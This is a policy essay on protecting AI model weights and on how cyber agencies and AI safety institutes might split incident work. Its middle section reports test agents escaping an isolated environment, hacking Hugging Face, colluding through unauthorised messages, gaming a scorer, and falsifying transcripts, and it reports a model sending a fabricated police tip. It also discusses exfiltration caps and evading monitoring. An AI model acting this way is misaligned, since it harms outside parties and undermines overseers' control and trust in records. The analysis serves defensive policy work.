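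The cap also limits what customers can receive. Suppose each token of text takes about four bytes to send and each user receives 50 tokens a second while the model is answering. The table shows how many users the line could then serve at once, ignoring compression and the extra data that every network connection needs.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Users served at once |
|---|---|---|
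| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 625 |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 8 |

The last row corresponds to RAND's suggestion for SL4 that the data leaving the protected setup in a year should total no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights. RAND says that finding the right figure needs more research. A cap that tight might be tolerable for a research team with a few users, but it would be unworkable for a public chatbot on a single line. The developer could run many copies of the model, each with its own cap, but a thief who got into several could take a different part of the weights from each.

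RAND's experts heatedly debated such caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to combine with normal service, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Judging by the arithmetic, both groups could be right, but about different services.

Copying could also take less time than these figures suggest, because a thief may not need the whole file at full precision. RAND says models still work fairly well with only four bits per weight, which would halve the time in this example. In a model with many specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND advises developers to assume that at most a tenth of the file's size is needed for it to be useful. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, the theft would then take nine days instead of 93.

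Even 93 days may be too short for defenders to notice a theft if they aren't monitoring the line. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A cap mainly gives defenders time, and it works much better when combined with monitoring. Because the thief shares the line with customers, taking most of the capacity will slow down the service, while taking only a little will make the theft take longer.

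Imposing the cap is ordinary network engineering, and any cyber agency could explain how to do it. Choosing the limit is harder because it requires information developers have about their own services: how much text customers need, whether the model also produces images or video, and how far the developer can compress its output.

Someone also has to find out how much of the model a thief could discard and still have a dangerous one. This means shrinking the model or removing parts of it, then testing what is left, for instance on questions about biological weapons. A safety institute already runs such tests on complete models and, unlike the developer, has no reason to prefer a result that allows a looser cap.

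### Where developers stand

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3 and that this was well below what they needed against China. American officials had recently said that both companies had developed software that could break some of the encryption protecting financial systems and national security information.

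Anthropic's own account is broadly consistent with this. According to The Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in a risk report published in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so the admission is probably the best public evidence available. It also fits Rosen's view that Anthropic hasn't fully reached SL3, a level meant to cover insiders. Anthropic's claim that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either is less convincing, because the company has an interest in saying so and can't see most of its rivals' defences.

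The public knows little about how the assessors reached their ratings. RAND said its levels were meant to help companies with their own planning, not to serve as a standard with a compliance process, so two competent assessors could rate the same company differently.

Security levels don't seem to have changed much since February 2024, when Jeffrey Ladish, the director of the research group Palisade and a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed in a talk that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the published version of the talk, also describes how Anthropic's security team had grown from two people working part-time in 2022 to a few dozen. Each level covers a wide range, so a company could improve a great deal without reaching the next one. But models have become far more capable since 2024, and stealing one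 would now be worth much more. If RAND's estimate of six to twelve months is right, both companies could reach SL3 during 2027, which would still leave them open to the state hackers Rosen worries about.

### What stronger security costs

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the main drawback of security is lost speed. Developers have to hire people and buy equipment, but this matters less to them than the delay to research and products. Restricting access to the weights leaves fewer employees able to contribute to the work, and when teams can't tell each other what they are doing, fewer people will notice a mistake or suggest a better idea. Brundage also rules out some classic security measures. For example, American developers can't require a security clearance for everyone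 because they rely on so many foreign researchers.

Competition makes these burdens harder for companies to accept. Brundage thought no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. A company that halved the speed of its research for security would soon fall behind, and its researchers might leave for a competitor. Most individual measures slow research much less, so companies add them gradually and stop when they think more would slow them too much. Brundage expected the resulting security to be too weak to stop the most capable states. A company may also escape many of the consequences of a theft, because the public might never learn of it and much of the harm would fall on other people.

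Ladish roughly guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget and perhaps five years of research and development. He took the five years from RAND's work and stressed that he had no precise basis for the budget figure. Nobody seems to have published a better one. RAND's experts also disagreed strongly about what the higher levels would require, especially how many people could keep access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen or fewer, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

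Brundage still thinks that developers can protect the weights of their most important models. The files are very large and few people need to handle them directly, so a data centre can let questions and answers through while making it hard to get the file out. He compares this to the secret keys behind secure websites, which companies use constantly and rarely lose. The comparison is imperfect because those keys are tiny and the devices that hold them do one simple thing, whereas a large model needs many chips and complicated software that changes all the time.

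Brundage argues that weights are still worth stealing even if a rival can distil the model instead, because distilled models have tended to be worse than the originals. His example, DeepSeek's R1, dates from early 2025 and is now old. His argument weakens as distillation improves, but only a nearly perfect copy would make the weights worthless to a thief.

Brundage's main proposal is to share the costs. He wants governments and charitable donors to pay for research on confidential computing, which in his view wasn't yet practical for the largest models. He also wants them to fund free, well-documented software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. The British government already supports research in this area. Sharing would reduce what each company spends on developing these tools, but it would do less to ease the daily inconvenience of working under tight restrictions.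 Rosen thinks developers would also benefit from classified assessments of the threats they face and from specialised cybersecurity expertise, which cyber agencies could supply.

### Research insights

A thief who can't get the weights may try to steal the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. A rival who learned a developer's methods could therefore save a lot of time and hardware.

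Research insights are small enough to memorise and have no single location. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an employee can give one away at a conference without noticing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. The experts they consulted considered recruiting or deceiving employees highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

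The main way to protect insights is compartmentalisation, where each person knows only what their work requires. At the first two of the five security levels for insights, this and the other measures are good ordinary practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme to detect insiders. At the top two, a company might have to vet its staff to government standards, have them work in shielded rooms, and restrict their travel and their conversations with outsiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights, because the restrictions affect everyone's daily work. A company can choose different levels for each, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its insights.

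Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of a developer's insights would cost too much, and he thinks a big joint effort would be better directed at protecting the weights. An insight is only useful to someone who has the chips to apply it, and governments can control chips to some extent. His argument is weaker for a state that already has plenty of chips, because a good idea may be worth more to it than a copy of a model that will be out of date in a year.

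Protecting research insights is ordinary security by the substitution test. A chip designer's engineers also carry secrets in their heads, and counterintelligence services have long warned such people about foreign recruiters. AI expertise is useful mainly for deciding which insights are valuable enough to justify restrictions, and the developer's researchers are usually the best judges of that.

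## When the model is the intruder

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers found that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported such cases, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, an article on the security news site CyberScoop (Johnson, 2026).

Between July and October, the four companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* About half affected an outside party, such as Australia's Medicare portal. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, who wrote the article, thinks the true number is probably over 80.

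Cyber agencies normally handle break-ins, but they are used to intruders who work for someone. Here the intruder was a product that its developer was testing. The sorting tests described earlier don't help much, because the agents were plainly hacking but no person had meant them to attack anyone outside.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

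Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an "autonomous AI agent", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI says in its technical report it noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced this on 21 July. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

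### Who did what

It took more than one team to contain the breach, reconstruct what had happened on the two companies' networks, explain why the agents had acted as they did, and change the tests.

Hugging Face's own security team stopped the activity on its systems. It had begun forensic work, using its own open-source models, before the two companies spoke, according to SecurityBrief US. OpenAI took standard incident-response steps. It stopped the tests, removed administrator accounts that the agents had created, and rebuilt the affected machines.

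OpenAI also had to decide which models to stop, which requires knowing how they are related and what they may have learned. Some of the agents involved came from a model that OpenAI had trained while agents were already exchanging unauthorised messages. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work using the research model's family and locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and others derived from it.

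OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were leaving each other messages. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders found a serious compromise and fixed what they could, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time. A specialist in agents' behaviour might have seen it, though this is easier to say in hindsight.

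The two companies compared evidence to reconstruct the network events. Login credentials OpenAI found among the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face already knew an attacker had taken. OpenAI also brought in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike to check its findings. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

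Government seems to have played little part in this work. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told the federal cyber agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI's account of its initial response names no government body among its partners.

OpenAI turned to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning.

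Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for another way to pass. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Someone who saw only the network records might well have assumed that the agents were stealing answers. The transcripts also showed agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task and joining in anyway.

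OpenAI itself cut off most network access from the test environment and isolated the agents more strictly. Both are ordinary security measures. Its longer-term plans include monitoring models' reasoning and changing how it trains them. The impossible tasks are a problem of test design, and a safety institute that writes such tests would know how to look for them.

CrowdStrike helped identify improvements, but the review by METR and Redwood did not cover OpenAI's planned changes, so it did not independently assess whether the changes to training will work. METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether a developer's countermeasures address the causes of the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

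### Who should investigate

Critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood, to test their models and respond to incidents. They ask why the companies don't work with more established cybersecurity or incident-response firms, Johnson reports.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did use an established firm, CrowdStrike, and wrote in a July update that it had worked with the firm since the early days of the response (OpenAI, 2026). CrowdStrike helped check what the agents had done on the networks, while METR and Redwood examined what OpenAI calls alignment issues, meaning ways the models' behaviour departed from what their developer intended.

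The main reply to the critics is that interpreting an agent's reasoning and behaviour is a different skill from investigating a network. The questions outsiders asked in July support this. The security company Penligent asked how the model had entered Hugging Face and what it had accessed, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Greenblatt, who had not yet joined the investigation, asked whether the two models had colluded. METR's questions include whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

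To answer METR's questions, an investigator has to read the transcripts, run the model again under different conditions and study its training, because network logs don't contain the answers. METR has an interest in saying so, but the argument seems right. Human hackers rarely leave a written record of their reasoning, so incident-response firms have had little reason to learn how to interpret one, though they could hire people who know how.

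The critics have a stronger case on the handling of evidence. Wijk and colleagues had planned a single two-day visit but went back twice, partly because the set of transcripts was incomplete. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Incident-response firms are used to intruders tampering with records, and know to look for copies the intruders couldn't reach. Anyone studying the agents' behaviour needs such copies to check whether the transcripts are accurate.

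AI specialists also have trouble with the amount of material. Wijk and colleagues handed much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is too much data for people to read.

Hiring different investigators would not make an investigation independent. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. OpenAI also set the dates that the METR and Redwood investigation covered, could remove non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The METR and Redwood investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders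 in future had affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating a plane crash. A bill in Congress would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks, according to CyberScoop. A public investigator with a legal right to the evidence would not depend on the developer's goodwill, but it would still need people who can trace an intrusion and people who can study a model's behaviour.

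Another bill, introduced in July, would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The bill would also give new powers to the secretaries of Homeland Security and Commerce, whose departments contain CISA and CAISSI respectively, and to the Director of National Intelligence.

### The October guidance

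Until the summer, American guidance on AI incidents dealt mainly with attacks on AI systems. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a NIST presentation from May, used a working definition shared with CISA that covered AI as the victim or target. Also in May, cyber agencies from five countries published advice on adopting AI agents (announced in CISA, 2026), but no safety institute co-authored it.

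CAISSI did help write the ten practices that followed in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies write that recent incidents show that traditional cybersecurity is important but also raise "novel considerations", mainly because agents act on their own and are good at hacking.

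Most of the advice builds on older guidance. Under the first practice, nine of the ten recommendations refer to existing NIST cybersecurity publications. The tenth is that developers should give agents instructions that clearly state the limits of their task. Companies give similar instructions to people they hire to test their security, but a developer has to measure how reliably an agent follows them. The Hugging Face transcripts suggest that knowing the limits doesn't always keep an agent within them.

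The table sorts the main recommendations, including some that National Law Review summarises, by whether they would make sense for any company with a network. The sorting is our own, not the agencies'.

| Practice | Ordinary security | Specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Limit access to systems and networks; build ways to stop activity quickly | State the limits of the agent's task; use AI systems as well as people to test the controls |
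| 2. Readiness | Run drills; set up a channel for outside reports | Define what counts as a control incident or a near miss |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch machines and networks | Watch the agent's reasoning and outputs |
| 4. Securing the monitors | Keep logs out of the intruder's reach | Expect the model's output to contain attacks on the monitoring systems |
| 5. Evidence | Keep time-stamped logs that resist tampering | Preserve weights and records of reasoning; check findings with a model from another family |
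| 6. Shutting down | Cancel stolen credentials; rebuild compromised systems | Pause similar agents and check whether they were involved |
| 7. Recovery | Restore from verified copies; fix the flaws | Avoid retraining that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify them and share a timeline | Share transcripts of what the agent did |
| 9. Government | Report cyber incidents to CISA and law enforcement as the law requires | Voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's AI security centre what the agent did and why |
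| 10. The public | Publish information where the law requires it | Nothing specific |

Nine of the ten practices contain both kinds of advice. Some of the AI-specific advice has no close equivalent in ordinary security. For example, retraining a model after an incident might teach it to hide the next intrusion, a risk that doesn't arise when restoring a server. Checking for this means testing the model's behaviour, which is work for a safety institute by the criterion set out earlier.

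In the guidance, the agencies also tell developers to give particular attention to ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. Like the insiders in RAND's framework, an agent inside a developer's network already has some access.

NIST's findings from a May workshop of more than 400 participants also suggest that ordinary incident response isn't enough. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants said that conventional monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour, and that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many services. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident because a model can respond differently under similar conditions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the findings in November, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers,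 deployers and users as one area for future work.

The guidance is less useful to victims. TechRadar's author notes that none of the victims on the list was training or testing an agent when it was affected, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience. The author advises potential victims to keep their own logs, since the developer holds the agent's transcripts. The author's company works in security, but the advice is sensible because developers can be slow to notice or report what their agents have done. OpenAI, for example, notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. Cyber agencies already help victims of other attacks and could help these victims too.

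### Dividing an incident by task

If a government made its cyber agency responsible for hacks and its safety institute responsible for misbehaving models, the Hugging Face incident would fall to both. Alone, the cyber agency could help contain the breach but might not understand why the agents had acted as they did. The institute might understand the agents but have little experience tracking an intruder through another company's network.

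Responders may also not know at first what kind of incident they face. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but only an investigation could show whether someone had sent the agent or it was a control incident. A rule that depends on the answer does little to help responders decide whom to call on the first day.

Even the agencies describe control incidents differently. NSA (2026) says they involve actions with real-world impacts, while the joint document includes incidents that affect nobody outside the developer. Some control incidents involve no hacking. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the tip went undetected for 72 days. A cybersecurity agency could do little to help explain that incident.

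Dividing the work by task avoids these difficulties. The cyber agency can help contain a breach and trace what happened on the network, whoever or whatever caused it. The safety institute can study the agent's behaviour and advise on safer tests, whether or not the agent hacked anyone. The October guidance already divides reporting in much this way. Cyber incidents go to CISA, and accounts of the agent's behaviour go to CAISSI and the NSA. Sending those accounts to the NSA gives a cyber agency information it may need to make sense of what it finds on the network.

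A House bill on AI agents takes a similar approach to standards. NIST would write security standards for agents and work with CISA to ensure that civilian federal agencies apply them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). A safety institute and a cybersecurity agency can therefore work on the same incident without either having to run all of it, provided they share the transcripts and network logs.

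## The case for safety institutes working on weight security

Protecting model weights is mostly ordinary security, which cyber agencies understand better than safety institutes do. There is still a reasonable case for giving the institutes part of the work. It rests on four claims:

- Theft undoes the safeguards that institutes test.
- The protection a model needs depends on what it can do, which institutes measure.
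- Institutes already have developers' trust and technical access to their models.
- Some of the research has no other owner.

Each claim faces an obvious objection, and the claims don't all support the same kind of work. An institute could rate how dangerous a model would be if stolen, research ways to protect weights, help write security standards, or inspect developers' defences.

### Theft and safeguards

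When a safety institute tests a closed model's safeguards, it is mostly testing a service that the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights can get around those safeguards, so a good test result only holds while the weights are secure.

A stolen model could be more dangerous than an equally capable one released on purpose, because a developer that plans to publish its weights can prepare. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), identifies two of the most important precautions: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and giving auditors full access so that they can measure what the model does after someone has tampered with it. A developer that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to do either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights would pose similar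 risks to openly released ones, "but potentially without any of the mitigations".

But a thief may not gain much time, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to catch up with the leading closed models within months. A patient attacker could wait for one instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), this was slightly more than in October 2025. Four months can still mean a noticeable difference in ability. The average gap on Epoch's index of general capability was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

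In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. In October, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

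Whether a few months matter depends partly on who steals the model. A criminal gang has little reason to steal a closed model when open ones are free to download and cheap to run. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open. A state with its own data centres may care less about cost and more about having the best model before its targets are ready.

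The lag gives those targets time to prepare. As AISI points out, defenders who can use the best closed models have a chance to act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Someone who steals a closed model doesn't have to wait, and the theft may go undetected, whereas everyone knows that attackers have an open-weight model once it is released. The published estimates also measure the lag from release dates, so a thief who takes the weights before release gains additional weeks or months.

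Even short delays can matter in hacking. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. This also supports the objection, since GLM-5.3 was open-weight and nobody had to steal its weights.

An average lag is also a poor guide just after a sudden advance. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind that trend, as AISI estimates, they would take 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. They may catch up sooner. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 had by August beaten two leading American models on a test of finding known security flaws, though it trailed both on a test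 of exploiting them. AISI says its estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

A state that can steal one model may also be able to steal the next, and so stay at the frontier instead of gaining a few months once. Even a few months' lead from theft could become far more valuable than it is now if AI systems come to do much of the research on their successors. Thiergart argues that progress could then speed up so much that a developer set back by sabotage for only weeks or months might never recover. This forecast about automated research may be wrong.

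The cyber estimates don't apply to biology or other dangerous subjects, where the lag could be longer or shorter. The objection therefore holds for only some models, and to find out which, someone has to compare each closed model, without its safeguards, to the best open-weight models. The institutes already make such comparisons. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that CAISI and AISI later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the American leaders.

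### Matching protection to the model

Strong security is expensive and slows research, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest measures for the most dangerous models. Safety institutes measure how dangerous a model is, but they could send each result to a cybersecurity agency and leave the security work to specialists.

A cyber agency that bases its security advice on a safety institute's tests needs new results as the model changes. Developers save many copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and these can differ a lot in ability. Suppose an institute tests a checkpoint in January and finds it mediocre at hacking, so the cyber agency advises the developer to protect it against criminals. By March, after further training on programming tasks, a new checkpoint can find and exploit software flaws without help. The agency's advice is now out of date, but the agency won't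 know unless someone tests the new checkpoint.

The January checkpoint is also more worrying now, even though the file hasn't changed. The developer has learned that a few more months of training can make it good at hacking, and a thief with enough computing power and skill might be able to do the same. If the checkpoint is on a less protected server because it was rated harmless, it is an attractive target.

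Something similar happened in public with the GLM models. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that both used the same base model and that every improvement came from post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, but Axios reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Z.ai evidently thought that two months of work had changed how carefully it needed to handle the model. How much the model improved is uncertain, because the most impressive scores are Z.ai's own.

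An institute could deal with much of this by testing more often and sending the cyber agency each new result. The AI Security Institute could do this through its existing partnership with the NCSC. But the institute also needs information from the agency, because a model's danger depends on who is using it. In a Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens to work with, and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million. An institute that assumes a thief has a small budget could therefore badly underestimate the model's danger. The cyber agency is more likely to know how much a foreign intelligence service would spend.

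Ratings also have to account for future models, because security takes time to build. RAND estimates that a company may need six to twelve months just to reach SL3. Lyptus found that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow more than fourfold in a year, from about three hours to about 13. A company that started building protection only after a test showed it was necessary would finish too late. Someone therefore has to forecast what the next model will be able to do, and the institute's past results are a good starting point.

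The institute and the cyber agency therefore need to stay in contact while the developer keeps training models. The institute's job would be to say which checkpoints need protecting, from whom, and how soon that might change. It wouldn't include designing the network or vetting the staff.

### Trust and access

Developers already give the institutes access that few outsiders have. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI details of their safeguards and access to non-public tools so that it could look for weaknesses, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 all five major American developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. NIST says that CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings and that experts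 from other parts of government can take part. A new body might need years to build similar relationships.

This access is less useful for weight security than it sounds. AISI uses "model security" to mean how well safeguards hold up, and a tester can learn a great deal about that without finding out who can copy the weights. To judge how well the weights are protected, the tester would need to see network diagrams, access logs and staff procedures, which are outside the usual scope of model testing.

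Developers also provide this access voluntarily. If an institute asked for those documents, developers might become less willing to share their models, which would make it harder for the institute to do its existing work. CAISI had no permanent basis in law as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so it would have had little recourse if that happened.

No leading developer seems to have said publicly that it would withdraw its models from an institute that inspected its security, and no institute seems to have said that it fears this. Developers' public statements about the institutes are friendly, but they are about testing. When the British institute changed its name in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a UK government press release that the company would keep working closely with it to evaluate AI capabilities, but he didn't mention inspection.

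Developers' behaviour suggests that voluntary access is fairly robust. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over autonomous weapons. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI while two lawsuits were open. Developers have reasons to stay on good terms with the institutes, because the institutes find flaws that developers can fix and voluntary tests may help developers avoid compulsory ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have also undergone outside assessments of their security, so they accept at least some scrutiny of it.

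The METR and Redwood investigators admitted that worry about future invitations influenced parts of their report on the Hugging Face incident. An institute that inspected a developer's security on the same terms would face similar pressure, and its report would be more sensitive, because a list of weaknesses in the developer's defences would help a thief and embarrass the developer.

Developers also worry about the testers' own security. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and found that developers restrict evaluators' access out of security concerns. The paper lists model theft as one of seven risks. The study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and independent researchers rather than government regulators, but an institute that holds sensitive material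 is also an attractive target. Institutes therefore have a modest reason to learn about weight security whatever their mandate, since developers can safely share more with institutes that are better at protecting it.

In the United States, the meaning of "voluntary" is becoming less clear. An executive order from June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of certain models, with a classified threshold determining which ones, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The White House finalised a framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it covered weight security.

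### Research without an owner

Some research on weight security requires both people who know how large models run and people who know how to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart gives several examples. Nobody knows whether a developer could still serve a model to customers at SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. It is also unclear how to monitor AI agents that might act as malicious insiders, or how to simplify training software so that there is less of it to attack. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, which invites information for a joint programme that includes the institute and the NCSC, describes the general difficulty as protecting weights without undermining performance and availability.

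Neither a developer nor a cyber agency is ideal to take charge of this work. A developer has the models and the data centres but may prefer not to share its solutions. A cyber agency has experience with highly secure systems but may never have run a large model for millions of users.

Some people are now working on these problems, however. Gekker and colleagues set out projects on confidential computing, which their experts ranked fourth in importance for AI security, and on tamper-resistant hardware for weights, which came eighth. Thiergart's industry task force had around 40 people in 2025. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) has invited proposals for ways to sign weights cryptographically, so that anyone who receives a model can check whether someone has altered it. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware (Pogorelec, 2026,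 *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

Much of this technology is still at an early stage. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of records from real chips, so it couldn't show whether the scheme works on the hardware it is meant for. An institute could test such products with realistic models and publish the results. But a university or standards body with the right equipment could do the same, so this is more a reason for public funding than a reason to choose a safety institute.

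The case is stronger for questions that require measuring what a model can do. One is how much of a model a thief could discard and still have something dangerous. Another is how far an AI agent could get if it attacked the servers it runs on, which Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. AISI already builds simulated networks for agents to attack, though these lack active defenders and don't penalise an agent for setting off alarms. It could build one that resembles a developer's weight servers, add the missing defences with the NCSC's help, and test unreleased models on it. Few other organisations have both simulated networks and access to unreleased models from several developers.

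LASR's method of choosing topics, which is to look for gaps in others' work, would also suit a safety institute. LASR passed over standards for listing the components of AI systems because it decided others were already doing enough on them. An institute using this method would probably leave secure chip design to others, and might have to drop some of its own projects as cyber agencies hire more people who understand AI.

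### Rating, research, standards and inspection

The table shows roughly how much each claim supports each kind of work, after allowing for the objections.

| Claim | Rating danger | Research | Standards | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft undoes safeguards | Strong support | Some | Little | Little |
| Protection depends on ability | Strong support | Some | Some | Little |
| Institutes have trust and access | Strong support | Some | Little | Weak, since the access is voluntary and covers other things |
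| Some research has no other owner | Little | Strong for a few questions | Some | None |

The strongest case is for safety institutes to rate how dangerous a model would be if its weights were stolen, because they already do most of this work. They would also need to test more checkpoints, compare the results with those of open-weight models, and discuss likely attackers with the cybersecurity agency. There is also a good case for institutes to do weight security research that involves testing models.

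Institutes could contribute an important part of a security standard: the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. For example, a standard might require SL4 for any model that can complete a certain simulated attack without help. People who run such tests should help choose the attack and check a year later that it still separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The controls can come from RAND's work or NIST's catalogue.

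Even the best-informed body would struggle to write detailed rules that last. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start mainly with broad principles for advanced AI and make them more specific over time, because the risks are changing quickly and many safety practices are new. The weight controls up to SL3 are better established than most safety practices, so rules for them could probably be specific already. The level of model ability that triggers stronger controls is less settled, and an institute would have to keep revising it.

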